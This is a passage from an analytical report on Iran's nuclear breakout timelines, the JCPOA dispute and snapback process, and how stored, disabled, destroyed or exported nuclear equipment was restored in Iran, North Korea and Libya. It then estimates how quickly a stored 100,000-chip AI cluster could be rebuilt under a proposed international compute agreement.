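| 1.5 | 4 | 5.4 | 11.0 |

In Sharp's scenario for the original deal, Iran reinstalls two IR-1 cascades a month, and this step takes 6.6 months. At three cascades a month, close to the real pace of 2025, removing everything would provide about as much time as the 2015 deal, or somewhat more if the machines deliver only 4 SWU. A deal that only restored the 2015 limits would provide less time in every row.

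Both estimates assume that Iran already has the centrifuges. In Misztal and Ruhe's estimate, they are in a known store. Sharp's fastest case starts with none installed and requires about 5,000 finished machines within five months. Sharp acknowledges that the pace would drop if Iran had to build them first. The bottom row of the table shows this effect, using the average rate at which Iran added machines from 2021 to 2025.

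The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2025) concludes that the June 2025 strikes destroyed or disabled all of Iran's nearly 22,000 installed centrifuges. How fast Iran could now rebuild depends largely on its reserve of finished machines and its surviving workshops, which inspectors have been unable to check since February 2021.

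## How other governments used the warning

The 2015 deal was meant to give other governments about a year to stop Iran if it dashed for a bomb by expelling inspectors, reinstalling its centrifuges and enriching as fast as it could. Iran never tried this, but from May 2019 it exceeded the limits one at a time, usually announced each step beforehand, and offered to reverse course in return for sanctions relief. Other governments argued, negotiated and sabotaged for six years before Israel and the United States bombed the enrichment plants in June 2025, by which time the warning had shrunk from a year to days.

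### How the response was supposed to work

Under the UN Security Council's 2015 resolution, the IAEA's director general could report a serious concern to the agency's board and the Council "at any time", without waiting for the next quarterly report.

The deal also had a dispute procedure with a time limit on each step (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, *The Dispute Resolution Mechanism That Could Lead to the Snap Back*, 2020). A joint commission of the parties had 15 days to settle a complaint. Foreign ministers, an advisory board or both then had another 15 days, and the commission had five more to reconsider. After that, the complaining government could stop performing its own commitments and take the matter to the Security Council.

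The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the old UN sanctions lifted. A single permanent member could bring the sanctions back by vetoing it. Diplomats called this "snapback".

Without extensions, the whole procedure took 65 days. That was well under a one-year breakout time and still less than the three months that experts estimated in spring 2021, but by June 2025 it was longer than the breakout time. The IAEA estimates that Iran then had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. By the separative-work equations, turning 49 kilograms of this into enough for one bomb takes about 63 SWU if the tails are at 20%. The centrifuges Iran had in use that February could deliver about 120 SWU a day, so reconfiguring the cascades would have taken longer than the enrichment.

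### Iran's legal case

Iran maintained that it was using a remedy the deal allowed. In *SNSC in a Statement Addressing Nuclear Deal Parties* (2019), its Supreme National Security Council based the first cuts to its commitments on paragraphs 26 and 36. In paragraph 26 of the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), the United States agreed not to reimpose the sanctions it had lifted, and Iran said it would treat their return as grounds to stop performing some or all of its commitments. Paragraph 36 gives any party a similar right if the dispute procedure fails.

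President Rouhani called the May 2019 step "a surgical procedure to save the JCPOA, not to end it" in remarks published by the United States Institute of Peace. Iran gave the remaining parties 60 days to restore its oil and banking business, according to Crisis Group. Iran would resume its obligations in proportion if they did and cut back further in phases if they did not, Financial Tribune reported.

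Britain, France and Germany replied that Iran had skipped the dispute procedure. They regarded their own complaint of January 2020 as the first to trigger it. According to Iran Watch's *The JCPOA Dispute Mechanism*, the text appears to support them, because paragraph 36 requires a party to try to settle a dispute before it stops performing. Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, disagreed. His *Letter from Iranian Foreign Minister Javad Zarif to the U.N. Secretary General* lists complaints about American conduct that he had made in writing as early as May 2017.

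Iran had a better argument under paragraph 26, which has no such procedure and describes almost exactly what the United States did in 2018. But Iran's response also hurt the Europeans, who had not reimposed sanctions. They could do little about the American sanctions, because European banks and companies were unwilling to risk their business in the United States.

### Steps and responses

Inspectors generally confirmed Iran's steps within days.

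| Iran's step | When inspectors confirmed it | What other governments did next |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019: enriches above 3.67% | One day after Iran's notice | No formal complaint for six months |
| November 2019: prepares to restart Fordow | One day after Iran's letter | No formal complaint for two months |
| January 2020: drops all operational limits | Iran announced it publicly | Europeans trigger the dispute procedure nine days later |
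| January 2021: enriches to 20% | Three days after the IAEA reported the plan | Talks on restoring the deal begin in April |
| April 2021: enriches to 60% | Four days after the IAEA reported the plan | Talks continue, then stall in 2022 |
| June 2025: declares a new enrichment plant at Isfahan | Inspectors have never seen it | Israel attacks the next day |

These early steps did not look like emergencies. The Arms Control Association's *Iran Threatens to Breach Nuclear Deal* judged that the first steps, which were to build up larger stocks of low-enriched uranium and heavy water, would violate the deal but pose no immediate proliferation risk. The association's *Iran Announces Countermoves on Nuclear Deal* (2019) considered higher enrichment much more dangerous, but Iran's first increase in enrichment, two months later, was small.

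Britain, France and Germany triggered the dispute procedure on 14 January 2020. They extended the first stage on 23 January and then indefinitely on 4 February, according to Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*. The procedure was limited to 65 days, but the second extension removed that limit after three weeks. Iran filed its own complaint that July. Crowell's *Iran Triggers Dispute Resolution Mechanism Under JCPOA*, a law firm's note, points out that no party had ever taken the procedure to its end.

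Iran had made clear that it would treat any return of sanctions as grounds to stop complying. If the Europeans had used snapback, the deal's strongest penalty, to restore UN sanctions, they would probably have ended the deal and lost the limits and inspections that were left. That gave them a reason to hold back, though they could still threaten snapback for leverage. The United States tried to trigger snapback in August 2020, but most Security Council members held that the country had lost the right by leaving the deal.

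President Biden wanted to restore the deal, and talks opened in Vienna on 6 April 2021. The two sides came close to an agreement in early 2022, but Iran kept adding centrifuges during the talks. The added centrifuges strengthened Iran's bargaining position. They also made the old limits less valuable to the other side, because a restored deal would have provided less warning than the original.

### Sabotage and military strikes

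Five days after the Vienna talks opened, an explosion damaged the main Natanz plant. Iran blamed Israel, and had nearly all the plant's IR-1 cascades running again by late August. Two days after the explosion, Iran gave notice that it would enrich to 60%. It might have done so anyway, but if the attack prompted it, Israel had reduced IR-1 output for a few months and provoked a much larger and longer-lasting advance in Iran's enrichment.

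The attacks of 2025 did far more damage. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, a separate inspection treaty in force since 1974. Iran declared the Isfahan plant the same day. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel started bombing that day. The United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. The board's finding can hardly have caused the attacks, since an air campaign of that size takes much longer than a day to prepare, although *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (Alvira 2026) describes it as the apparent start of the escalation that ended in the strikes.

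The strikes put some 14,700 advanced centrifuges out of action, according to an Institute for Science and International Security estimate reported by Iran International. The Polish research institute PISM (2026) collected estimates of how far the strikes set Iran back, and they differed widely. President Trump said the strikes had "totally obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities, while the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought Iran could reconstitute them in three or four months. The CIA thought Iran would need at least 12 to 24 months to build a first warhead, and some outside experts said 8 to 12 months. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things, since building a warhead takes a good deal of work besides enrichment.

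The bombing also ended most inspections. *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (Rauf, 2025) calls the bombing a major blow to verification as well as to the nuclear programme. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA on 2 July. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume, but Iran cancelled that agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed another resolution demanding information.

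### The return of UN sanctions

Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, more than five and a half years after their first complaint and 51 days before their right to use it expired. The sanctions returned a month later. The UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) notes that six older Security Council resolutions again require Iran to suspend all enrichment. Iran disputes the resolutions' legitimacy, and the IAEA cannot check whether Iran is obeying them.

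The IAEA's board was also slow to act, though the agency's statute requires it to report non-compliance to the Security Council. The board put this off in June, September and November 2025 and again in March and June 2026 to give Iran time to change course, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States. On 9 September 2026, almost fifteen months after the finding of non-compliance, the board voted 23 to 3 to make the report. The Arms Control Association thinks the Council is unlikely to act, because Russia and China opposed the decision and both have vetoes (*IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026).

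### The situation in late 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after a round of indirect US–Iranian talks in Geneva. A ceasefire began on 8 April, and on 18 June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war, which gave them 60 days to negotiate a nuclear agreement. They missed the 17 August deadline. Xinhua's *Iran's atomic chief says nuclear talks not authorized by supreme leader* (2026) gives the dates from the ceasefire onward.

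In September Iran proposed reopening the Strait of Hormuz, which it had closed during the war, and starting nuclear talks on seven conditions. The United States accepted some of them. Mohsen Rezaei, who represents the supreme leader on Iran's Supreme National Security Council, called that inadequate (Arms Control Association, *U.S., Iran Threaten Escalation as Diplomacy Stalls*, 2026). On 12 November Trump said the United States did not need a deal and moved Vice President Vance, who had worked on the talks, to domestic issues (Arms Control Association, *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks*, 2026). Iran refuses to send its enriched uranium abroad (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*). On 7 December the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said the supreme leader had not authorised nuclear talks with the United States.

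Nobody outside Iran can say how many centrifuges survive. In June 2026 the IAEA wrote that it could give no information on Iran's current inventory, or on whether Iran was still making centrifuges. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* says that the things inspectors still need to verify include the centrifuges Iran built before the war but never installed.

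Some of them could be at Isfahan, where Iran had declared the new enrichment plant. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported in November that the IAEA still did not know exactly where that plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Some could also be at Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site near Natanz that nobody bombed in June 2025. CSIS's *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program* mentions considerable speculation that the site holds centrifuge parts, but satellite images cannot confirm this.

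Some evidence suggests that Iran has not rebuilt. Israel and the United States hit the Karaj centrifuge workshop again in 2026, and Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* found no sign in satellite images of resumed enrichment or of repairs to the above-ground centrifuge factories. A small underground plant might not show up in such images.

Iran now cites the attacks as a reason to keep inspectors out. It argues that it has no solid guarantee that the United States won't use inspectors' findings to choose targets, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The four Western governments call this stonewalling and say inspectors have no technical reason to stay away.

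### Why the warning did not stop Iran

Governments responded to the warning with sanctions, negotiation, sabotage and eventually bombing, but they did not agree on a goal. The Europeans wanted the old deal back, the first Trump administration wanted a broader one, and Israel wanted Iran to stop enriching. "A lack of political will" is therefore too vague an explanation, though the dates largely support it for the first years, when inspectors confirmed changes within days and the Europeans took six months to complain. The board's repeated delays after June 2025 also fit. Detection worked at first but got worse as the crisis went on, since inspectors could no longer track centrifuge production after February 2021.

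Others put more weight on how gradually Iran broke the limits. A dash for a bomb would have forced governments to decide how to respond, but going from 3.67% to 4.5% enrichment did not seem worth a war or the end of the deal. Yet by September 2020 Iran had used up most of the year of warning without triggering the response that the warning was meant to allow. This seems the most useful explanation for anyone designing a similar agreement, though it does not excuse every delay. Enriching to 60% was a large and obvious step, and the deal's only penalty for it was snapback.

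Iran and many critics of Trump's policy begin their account earlier, with the American withdrawal. Iran stayed within the main limits for a year after the United States left, even though it had lost the sanctions relief it had bargained for. The withdrawal also weakened the threat of further sanctions, because American sanctions were already doing most of the economic damage.

This explains Iran's first steps better than its later ones. Iran began enriching to 60% and installed most of its advanced centrifuges after Biden took office and offered to return to the deal. Iran replied that a later president could leave again, and Biden could not promise that none would.

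## Storage compared with disabling, destroying and exporting equipment

Some critics of the 2015 deal wanted Iran to destroy its surplus centrifuges instead of storing them. Ways of putting equipment out of use differ mainly in what a government must do to reverse them. It can reconnect stored equipment, but it must repair disabled equipment, for instance if cables were cut or pipes were filled with glue. It must build or buy replacements for destroyed equipment, and it must either recover or replace exported equipment.

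North Korea once reversed a set of disabling measures in two to three weeks, faster than Iran rebuilt two cascades from storage, although one would expect recovery to take longer with each step from storage to disabling, destruction and export. A government that has destroyed its old machines may also replace them with better ones.

### The argument over destroying the centrifuges

According to Nephew's Brookings article, Kuperman wanted Iran to destroy its old IR-1s so that it could not use them in a breakout. Kuperman's Belfer Center post warns that, after a three-month breakout, Iran could announce that it had a bomb and would use it against anyone who attacked its nuclear sites. Iran might be bluffing, but nobody could be sure.

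Nephew thought that destroying the IR-1s would be very bad policy, even if it made "good television footage". Centrifuges break down in normal use, so Iran would then demand a production line for replacements. Analysts looking for a secret enrichment plant would have to distinguish suspicious activity from legitimate manufacturing. He feared a secret plant more than the declared ones, so he preferred to leave the old machines in a monitored hall.

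Albright, who was more critical of the emerging deal, agreed about the spares, telling the Senate that storage removed any need for Iran to keep making IR-1s and IR-2ms. He also said that American negotiators had earlier preferred to disable the surplus machines in place. He considered moving the machines to storage one of the April framework's important provisions.

Nephew's objection applies to destroying all the IR-1s, but not to destroying most of them. At the rate Iran was withdrawing spares, ten years of replacements would have used about 2,500 of the roughly 12,000 in storage. Iran could have kept 3,000 and destroyed the other 9,000 without needing a production line before the ten-year limit on centrifuges expired. It needed hardly any spare IR-2ms, because Annex I, as published by the EEAS, allowed it to test no more than two at a time.

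For about five years, storage worked as Nephew had hoped. Iran seems to have stopped making IR-1s. According to a 2021 Iranian video analysed by the Institute for Science and International Security, a new assembly centre could handle them if assembly restarted. But the arrangement depended on inspectors, who lost access to the centrifuge workshops in 2021. By April 2022, according to FDD's *Iran’s Centrifuge Manufacturing Goes Underground* (2022), Iran was concentrating its production equipment at two sites, both probably under mountains. Storage had therefore delayed the problem of hidden manufacture without solving it.

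Kuperman's proposal would have done little to slow Iran in 2020–21, because Iran left almost all its stored IR-1s where they were. It might have mattered more after the explosion at Natanz in April 2021, when Iran may have needed as many as 2,300 spares for the repairs.

Destroying the IR-2ms instead of storing them would have delayed Iran longer. Most of the 1,044 or so it had installed by April 2021 probably came from storage. If Iran had built 500 a year, a plausible rate after the damage to its assembly centre, replacing them would have taken about two years.

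If the IR-2ms had been destroyed, Iran would probably have built other models instead. The Institute for Science and International Security thinks Iran had more success getting materials for the IR-4 and IR-6 than for the IR-2m. But Iran still took 20 months to fill a single research cascade with new IR-6s, so destroying the IR-2ms would probably have delayed the recovery of 2020–21 by a year or more. By 2025 the effect would have been small, because about nine in ten of Iran's advanced centrifuges were new.

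In January 2022, when governments were negotiating a return to the deal, Albright and his colleagues called for Iran to destroy its advanced centrifuges, warning that storing them would leave a breakout time of only five to six months, according to JNS's *Iran accelerated its deployment of advanced centrifuges*. That December, Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2022) added that stored machines would help Iran expand quickly if the deal collapsed or once its limits expired.

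If the deal had been revived, destroying Iran's advanced centrifuges would have delayed Iran five or six months longer than storing them. The revived deal would have put about 1,860 of these machines into storage. Iran could have reinstalled them in about six weeks at its fastest recorded pace, but replacing them at its average rate of about 260 new machines a month would have taken about seven months. The difference would have been larger if Iran had also had to restart its workshops, and smaller if it had a hidden reserve of finished machines.

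### The Arak reactor vessel

The negotiators were stricter about the unfinished Arak reactor. Iran had to remove its calandria, the vessel that holds the fuel, and fill it with concrete. The reactor could have produced about eight kilograms of plutonium a year, roughly enough for one bomb. Iran kept the calandria, which the IAEA confirmed in January 2016 was inoperable.

Three years later, Salehi said on Iranian television that Iran had prepared a way around it. In the translation published as MEMRI's *Iran's Nuclear Chief Salehi* (2019), he says Iran poured the concrete into the vessel's tubes, which were three or four metres long, but had secretly bought the same number of similar tubes. He said only he and the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, knew about the spare tubes, and that the other side would have demanded that Iran fill those with concrete too. He said Iran had "built new bridges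 that would enable us to go back faster if needed".

Salehi had a reason to exaggerate, since hard-liners were accusing the government of giving too much away. Even if the story is true, tubes are only part of a reactor vessel. Iran would still have had to build the rest, though it might have been able to. According to NTI's *Arak Nuclear Complex*, at least four foreign suppliers turned Iran down in the 1990s, and it began constructing the reactor on its own after getting some technical help from foreign experts.

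Salehi also denied that Iran had filled the pit in which the vessel sits. Annex I required concrete only in the vessel, so leaving the pit unfilled would not have been a breach, although Mosaic's *An Iranian Official Flaunts Violations of the Nuclear Deal* (2019) treats it as one. Radio Farda's *Nuclear Chief Says Iran Hid Information About Heavy Water Reactor* first made the same accusation and then corrected it. The secret tubes expose a different weakness in Annex I, which required Iran to declare every centrifuge rotor tube but required no such inventory of reactor tubes.

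Iran did not restore the original reactor in the nine years before Israel bombed the unfinished site in June 2025, but the concrete alone doesn't explain this. The deal had offered Iran foreign help to rebuild the reactor to a new design, which would have produced about 1.1 kilograms of plutonium in each fuel cycle of roughly 250 days. Enrichment also gave Iran a much quicker route to bomb material.

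### North Korea's disablement at Yongbyon

In November 2007 North Korea began disabling the plants at Yongbyon that made plutonium for its bombs. Crail reported in *Disablement Begins But Process Unclear* that the United States wanted to keep the plants out of operation for at least a year while talks continued.

Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, inspected the disablement work in North Korea in February 2008. In *Report of Visit to the Democratic People’s Republic of North Korea (DPRK)*, Hecker (2008) explains that "disablement" meant making a restart harder but not impossible. At the reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, workers cut a cable and two of the four steam lines. They also removed a crane, door mechanisms and the drives of the machines that cut open the fuel. They did not touch the shielded rooms where the chemical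 separation takes place, because these still held highly radioactive waste.

North Korea stored all the equipment it removed. Hecker estimated that restarting the whole complex would take 6 to 12 months. If North Korea also finished unloading the reactor and disabled or sold its fresh fuel, he thought restarting would take 12 to 18 months.

North Korea restored the reprocessing plant much sooner. In August 2008, during a dispute over inspections and the American list of state sponsors of terrorism, it threatened to restore its facilities. The following month, it put back the cables and equipment removed from the plant within two to three weeks, according to Zhang's *Is North Korea’s reprocessing facility operating?* (2009). Hecker had said in an interview that this plant was "disabled the least", as quoted in Crail's *North Korea Moves to Restart Key Nuclear Plant*.

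North Korea then resumed the disabling work, but on 14 April 2009 it announced that it would reverse the steps again. Ten days later it said it was reprocessing fuel. A restart was usually estimated to take two to four months, but Zhang found the claim plausible because the technicians had done the job before and could work around the clock under poor safety conditions. Inspectors had left, and neither air samples nor satellite images confirmed the restart. North Korea later said it had finished reprocessing 8,000 fuel rods by August, according to RNZ's *North Korea says it has more nuclear arms material* (2009).

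The reactor stayed shut for longer. North Korea had blown up the reactor's cooling tower on television in June 2008. On 2 April 2013 it announced that it would restart the reactor, which Hecker estimated would take at least six months (Freeman Spogli Institute's *Hecker responds to NKorea's intent to expand nuclear arsenal*). Satellite images showed steam about five months later, on 31 August. Engineers had connected the reactor to a new pump-house that used river water, rather than rebuild the tower, according to 38 North's *North Korea Restarting Its 5 MW Reactor* (2013). The IAEA also saw signs of operation from late August, but could not confirm them without access (DW's *N Korea reactor may be operational* (2014)).

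Neglect did more lasting damage at Yongbyon than dismantling. North Korea stopped building two larger reactors under a 1994 agreement, and by 2008 Hecker judged that neither could be salvaged. Part of the fuel plant also decayed so badly during that freeze that North Korea abandoned the building, but the small reactor restarted in 2003 with little trouble. In Iran, the deal encouraged maintenance because the stored IR-1s served as spares.

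North Korea also found another way to make bomb material. In November 2010 it showed Hecker a modern uranium enrichment plant at Yongbyon, which he estimated could make enough material for one or two bombs a year if the operators reconfigured it. None of the disablement steps had covered enrichment.

### Libya's shipments abroad

Libya announced in December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear weapons programme. In late January 2004 an American aircraft flew a first load of equipment and documents to Tennessee. According to the White House, the load weighed about 55,000 pounds (25 tonnes) and included centrifuge parts and UF6. A ship carried a much larger load in March, so the main removal was complete about three months after the announcement.

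Libya never tried to rebuild, so its case doesn't show how long rebuilding would take. It was also much easier to disarm than Iran. Libya had ordered 10,000 centrifuges from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but it had never built a working plant and could not make the most difficult parts itself. After governments broke up the network, Libya had no obvious way to replace what it had given up. If Iran had sent its centrifuges abroad in 2016, it would still have had its workshops and engineers who had already built about 20,000 machines.

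### What each method leaves behind and what it costs

The table compares the cases. The jobs differ in size, so the times can't rank the methods by themselves.

| Method | Case | What the government did to reverse it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Two cascades at the Natanz pilot plant | Refitted pipes and installed 328 centrifuges | At most 52 days, in 2019 |
| Disabling with parts kept | Yongbyon reprocessing plant | Put back cables and machinery | Two to three weeks, in 2008 |
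| Disabling beyond repair | Arak reactor vessel | Bought spare tubes, according to Salehi | Not reversed |
| Destruction | Yongbyon cooling tower | Connected a new pump-house | About five months for the whole reactor, in 2013 |
| Export | Libya's centrifuge equipment | Nothing | Not attempted |

Disabling was so easy to reverse at Yongbyon because the removed parts were few and kept nearby. A method delays a restart for longer if it removes something the government can neither replace nor work around. North Korea could work around the televised destruction of the cooling tower because the reactor only needed some way to get rid of heat.

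None of these methods takes away knowledge. Iran's technicians still knew how to assemble a cascade, and North Korea's engineers had already restarted their reactor once after a long shutdown. Both countries also kept their designs. Stored or disabled equipment can be returned to use without any new manufacturing. Destroying or exporting it forces a violator to make replacements, which helps only if manufacturing is slow or inspectors can monitor the workshops. In Iran, inspectors could monitor them for only about five years.

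Storage was relatively easy for Iran to accept. Salehi could tell Iranians that the country had preserved its enrichment capabilities and "lost nothing" by signing. The concrete at Arak was much harder to defend. Three years later, Salehi was still rebutting a claim, made in a Friday sermon, that Iran had filled the reactor's pit. Part of his defense was to call the redesign a "golden opportunity", so the promise of a better reactor seems to have made the loss easier to defend.

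North Korea also demanded more in return for steps that were harder to undo. It reportedly received $2.5 million for demolishing the cooling tower. It refused to bend its fresh fuel rods unless the United States did more in return, and bending them would have delayed a restart by several months. It also slowed the unloading of the reactor from 80 rods a day to 30 because it thought the other governments were behind on their promises.

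Export can be the hardest option for a government to accept, because the government gives up both the equipment and control over its return. In 2015 Iran agreed to dilute its surplus enriched uranium or sell it abroad in exchange for natural uranium. In November 2026, after two wars, it was refusing to send any abroad, RFE/RL reported. The memorandum it had signed with the United States that June required it, at minimum, to dilute the material, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). A White House official said Iran would dismantle its whole nuclear programme, but the two governments' accounts of the deal clashed, according to AFP's *Iran agrees to dismantle nuclear program under deal* (2026).

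Bombing destroys equipment without the owner's consent, but in Iran it also ended most inspections.

In 2015 the negotiators might have done better to demand that Iran destroy only the IR-2ms. These made up close to a third of the stored capacity, and Nephew's objection about spares would not have applied to them. Iran might still have refused, since they were its best machines. If it had agreed, it could have built more once the deal failed, but in 2020 it would have had none in storage to reinstall.

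## How fast a dismantled AI cluster could be rebuilt

A company with 100,000 AI chips in storage, next to a hall that still had power and cooling, could probably rebuild its cluster in three weeks to five months. AI has no counterpart to Iran's Hall B, so this estimate relies on how long companies took to install new clusters. In one of those cases, Meta also moved thousands of racks out of working data centres.

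*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes gathering AI chips in monitored facilities and banning anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together anywhere else. The H100 is an NVIDIA chip used in many of the clusters described here. A standard server holds eight, so the limit is two servers. Chips in the monitored facilities could still run existing models, so dismantling and storing a cluster would be stricter. It would also be closer to what Iran did with its centrifuges.

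### The parts of a cluster

Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis in 2024, is a well-documented example. *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster* (Kennedy, 2024) describes a tour of it sponsored by the server maker Supermicro. Each server has eight H100 chips, each rack has eight servers, and eight racks form a group of 512 chips. The four original halls hold about 25,000 chips each, so the full 100,000 chips take up about 12,500 servers in about 1,560 racks.

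The quickest way to remove this equipment is to unplug each rack and roll it away with the servers inside. Workers could also take the servers out of the racks. In Colossus, the servers slide out on trays after workers release the cooling hoses.

Taking the chips out of the servers is much slower. *From bare metal to a 70B model*, the AI company Imbue's account of setting up 4,088 H100s, describes technicians doing this to fix bad contacts. They slid a 200-pound (90-kilogram) server out of its rack, removed the cables above the chips and took the chips out, then repeated the steps in reverse.

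In an H100 server, the fastest links between chips are inside the server and stay there when it is removed from a cluster. NVIDIA's newer GB200 NVL72 links all 72 chips in a rack through switches in the same rack. Taking the rack apart would mean undoing factory work. NVIDIA's *How Dell Technologies Is Building the Engines of AI Factories* says the machine has 1.2 million parts. But Dell says it can build, test and ship a rack, test it again on site and hand it over in 24 hours.

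The network between racks has far more separate pieces. Each Colossus server has nine fast network links, one for each chip and one for its ordinary processors. The chips' links lead to three tiers of switches. Imbue's smaller cluster also had three tiers, with 320 switches and over 12,000 connections, or about three per chip. At that ratio, 100,000 chips would need about 300,000 connections. In Colossus, technicians cut every fibre to length and labelled it, so a company that lost its cables or its wiring plan would have to redo much of that work. If the fibres stayed in their overhead trays, workers would only have to plug in the ends at the racks.

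The training data and saved copies of the model are stored mostly on ordinary servers full of flash drives. Workers can remove and replace these servers much like the cluster's other servers. Software is the hardest part to take away because engineers can keep copies. Imbue installed an operating system on one server by hand, and the rest then installed theirs over the network.

Each Colossus rack also has power distribution units and a coolant unit with pumps, which could go into storage with the rack. The heavy equipment is elsewhere on the site. It includes the main power cables, large water pipes, chillers, and batteries that absorb sudden swings in the chips' power demand.

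### What would stay done

Most of the work of building an AI data centre, measured in time, comes before the first rack arrives. The largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe built a campus where Oracle runs chips for OpenAI. According to Epoch AI, land clearing began there at the end of May 2024 and the first building was fully operational by about 26 September 2025, 16 months later. Crusoe says the first two buildings had power within a year and that Oracle began delivering racks in June 2025. Installing the racks and getting them all working therefore took only the last three or four months.

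If an agreement required storing only the racks and network equipment, the buildings, substations, grid connection and cooling plant would remain, so a rebuild would repeat only about the last quarter of the original schedule.

When it has no better evidence, Epoch AI assumes that a data centre starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished. This period covers fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. A hall that had already held a cluster would not need fitting out, so rebuilding a cluster there would probably take less than 150 days.

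### How long installation has taken

| Site | Interval | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus, first 100,000 chips | First rack to start of training | 19 days |
| Colossus, first 100,000 chips | Start of project to whole cluster online | 122 days |
| Colossus, second 100,000 chips | xAI's count for the expansion | 92 days |
| Abilene, first building | First racks to full operation | 3 to 4 months |
| Meta, 129,000 chips | Emptying five data centres and installing the cluster | "A matter of months" |
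| Colossus 2 | Start of project to 200 megawatts | About 6 months |

The 19-day figure comes from NVIDIA (2024), which supplied the chips and network. HotHardware's *Configuring 100K NVIDIA H200 GPUs Usually Takes Years* points out that it covers only the period from hardware set-up to the first training, though accounts of Colossus sometimes treat it as the time for the whole project. NVIDIA does not say how many chips took part in that first training. Workers had installed more than 80 racks a day if all of them did, or about 20 a day if only one of the four halls was ready.

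Musk announced that xAI's full cluster had come online at the start of September 2024, 122 days after the project began (Fortune, 2024). Others had told xAI to expect the project to take 24 months.

xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* gives 276 days from groundbreaking to 200,000 chips, so the second 100,000 were complete about 154 days after the first. xAI's count of 92 days for the expansion must therefore leave out roughly two months.

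Meta's case is the closest to a rebuild because it involved moving so many racks. The company had usually built regions of five or more identical data centres. To create one large cluster, it emptied five of them and installed 129,000 H100s across the buildings, according to Meta (2025). Yee Jiun Song, a vice-president, said the buildings were serving live workloads and Meta had to take them down quickly without users noticing any outages (Oladimeji (2025), in *Meta Deploys Nvidia Clusters Across Five Data Centers*). To speed up the moves, Meta redesigned its loading docks, built robots and developed new packaging, according to Song, quoted by VAST Data. This suggests that getting racks through the doors can limit the pace even for a company with plenty of money and staff. The owner of an empty hall would not have to clear out old equipment first, as Meta did.

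Later sites grew faster. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Prometheus cluster grew from the equivalent of 490,000 H100s to 760,000 in the 90 days to 28 May 2026, or about 3,000 a day. At that rate, adding the equivalent of 100,000 H100s takes about a month. Workers installed fewer than 3,000 chips a day, though, because each newer chip does the work of several H100s.

The industry as a whole can install equipment faster than any single site. In May 2025 NVIDIA's finance chief said that the major cloud companies were deploying nearly 1,000 racks a week, with almost 72,000 Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 (Bisnow's *Nvidia Earnings Show Strong But Shifting Data Center Demand*). A government in a hurry could bring in some of the experienced crews from other sites.

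### What fails at start-up

Imbue, which was unusually frank about its problems, reported that about 10% of its servers failed to start because of faults such as miswired network cables, broken power supplies and missing internal wires. Technicians had to reseat fragile internal cables in about a quarter of them, probably because people knocked the cables loose whenever they worked on the chips. Taking servers apart for storage would involve the same kind of handling.

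The network was harder. The wiring plan for its top tier was wrong, which left Imbue with eight separate networks instead of one. After technicians rewired it, many connections kept failing and recovering, but only when carrying data. Imbue eventually wrote a program to send as much data as possible through every port at once, then disabled or repaired the ports that failed.

A company rebuilding a cluster that had worked before would not repeat a design mistake like that one if it kept the correct plan, but it would still have loose and dirty connections. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on training an open language model, also mentions badly seated cables during initial testing of the two clusters used.

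Testing single servers is quick. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of 2 to 2.5 hours that every server added to a cluster must pass. Operators can run such tests on thousands of servers at the same time. But *Guard* (2026) explains that a server can pass alone and still slow down a large training run, because some faults appear only under long, synchronised work. Imbue's test of several machines together could take 12 to 24 hours to reveal a problem.

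New hardware is especially unreliable. *SIGMA* (2025) reports that many training jobs on early-life accelerators failed within 5 to 20 minutes, often before any computation had begun. Chips that had run for a year before going into storage should do better, since their owner would already have replaced many of the bad ones. How well they would work after several years in storage is mostly unknown.

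Even a healthy cluster of about 100,000 chips fails often. At that scale, engineers at Meta had a failure every 18 minutes and needed up to 10 minutes to restart, which left 44% of the time for training (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*).

The network takes a lot of work to set up, but it causes few of these later failures. On a Meta job using 32,000 chips, switches and cables caused only 5% of the interruptions, while the chips' memory caused 23%. In Alibaba's clusters, 0.057% of the links between servers and switches fail each month, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). At that rate, a cluster with 100,000 links would have one failure about every 13 hours. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that a job on 100,000 chips would first fail within half an hour, but this assumes that links last five years on average,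 and real ones seem to last much longer.

### A worked example with 100,000 chips

Suppose the cluster has the same layout as Colossus and is stored on the same site, with no parts missing and its hall, power and cooling intact. Suppose also that the owner still has the software and wiring plan. The rebuild time then depends mainly on how far the owner had to take the cluster apart and how many technicians it can find.

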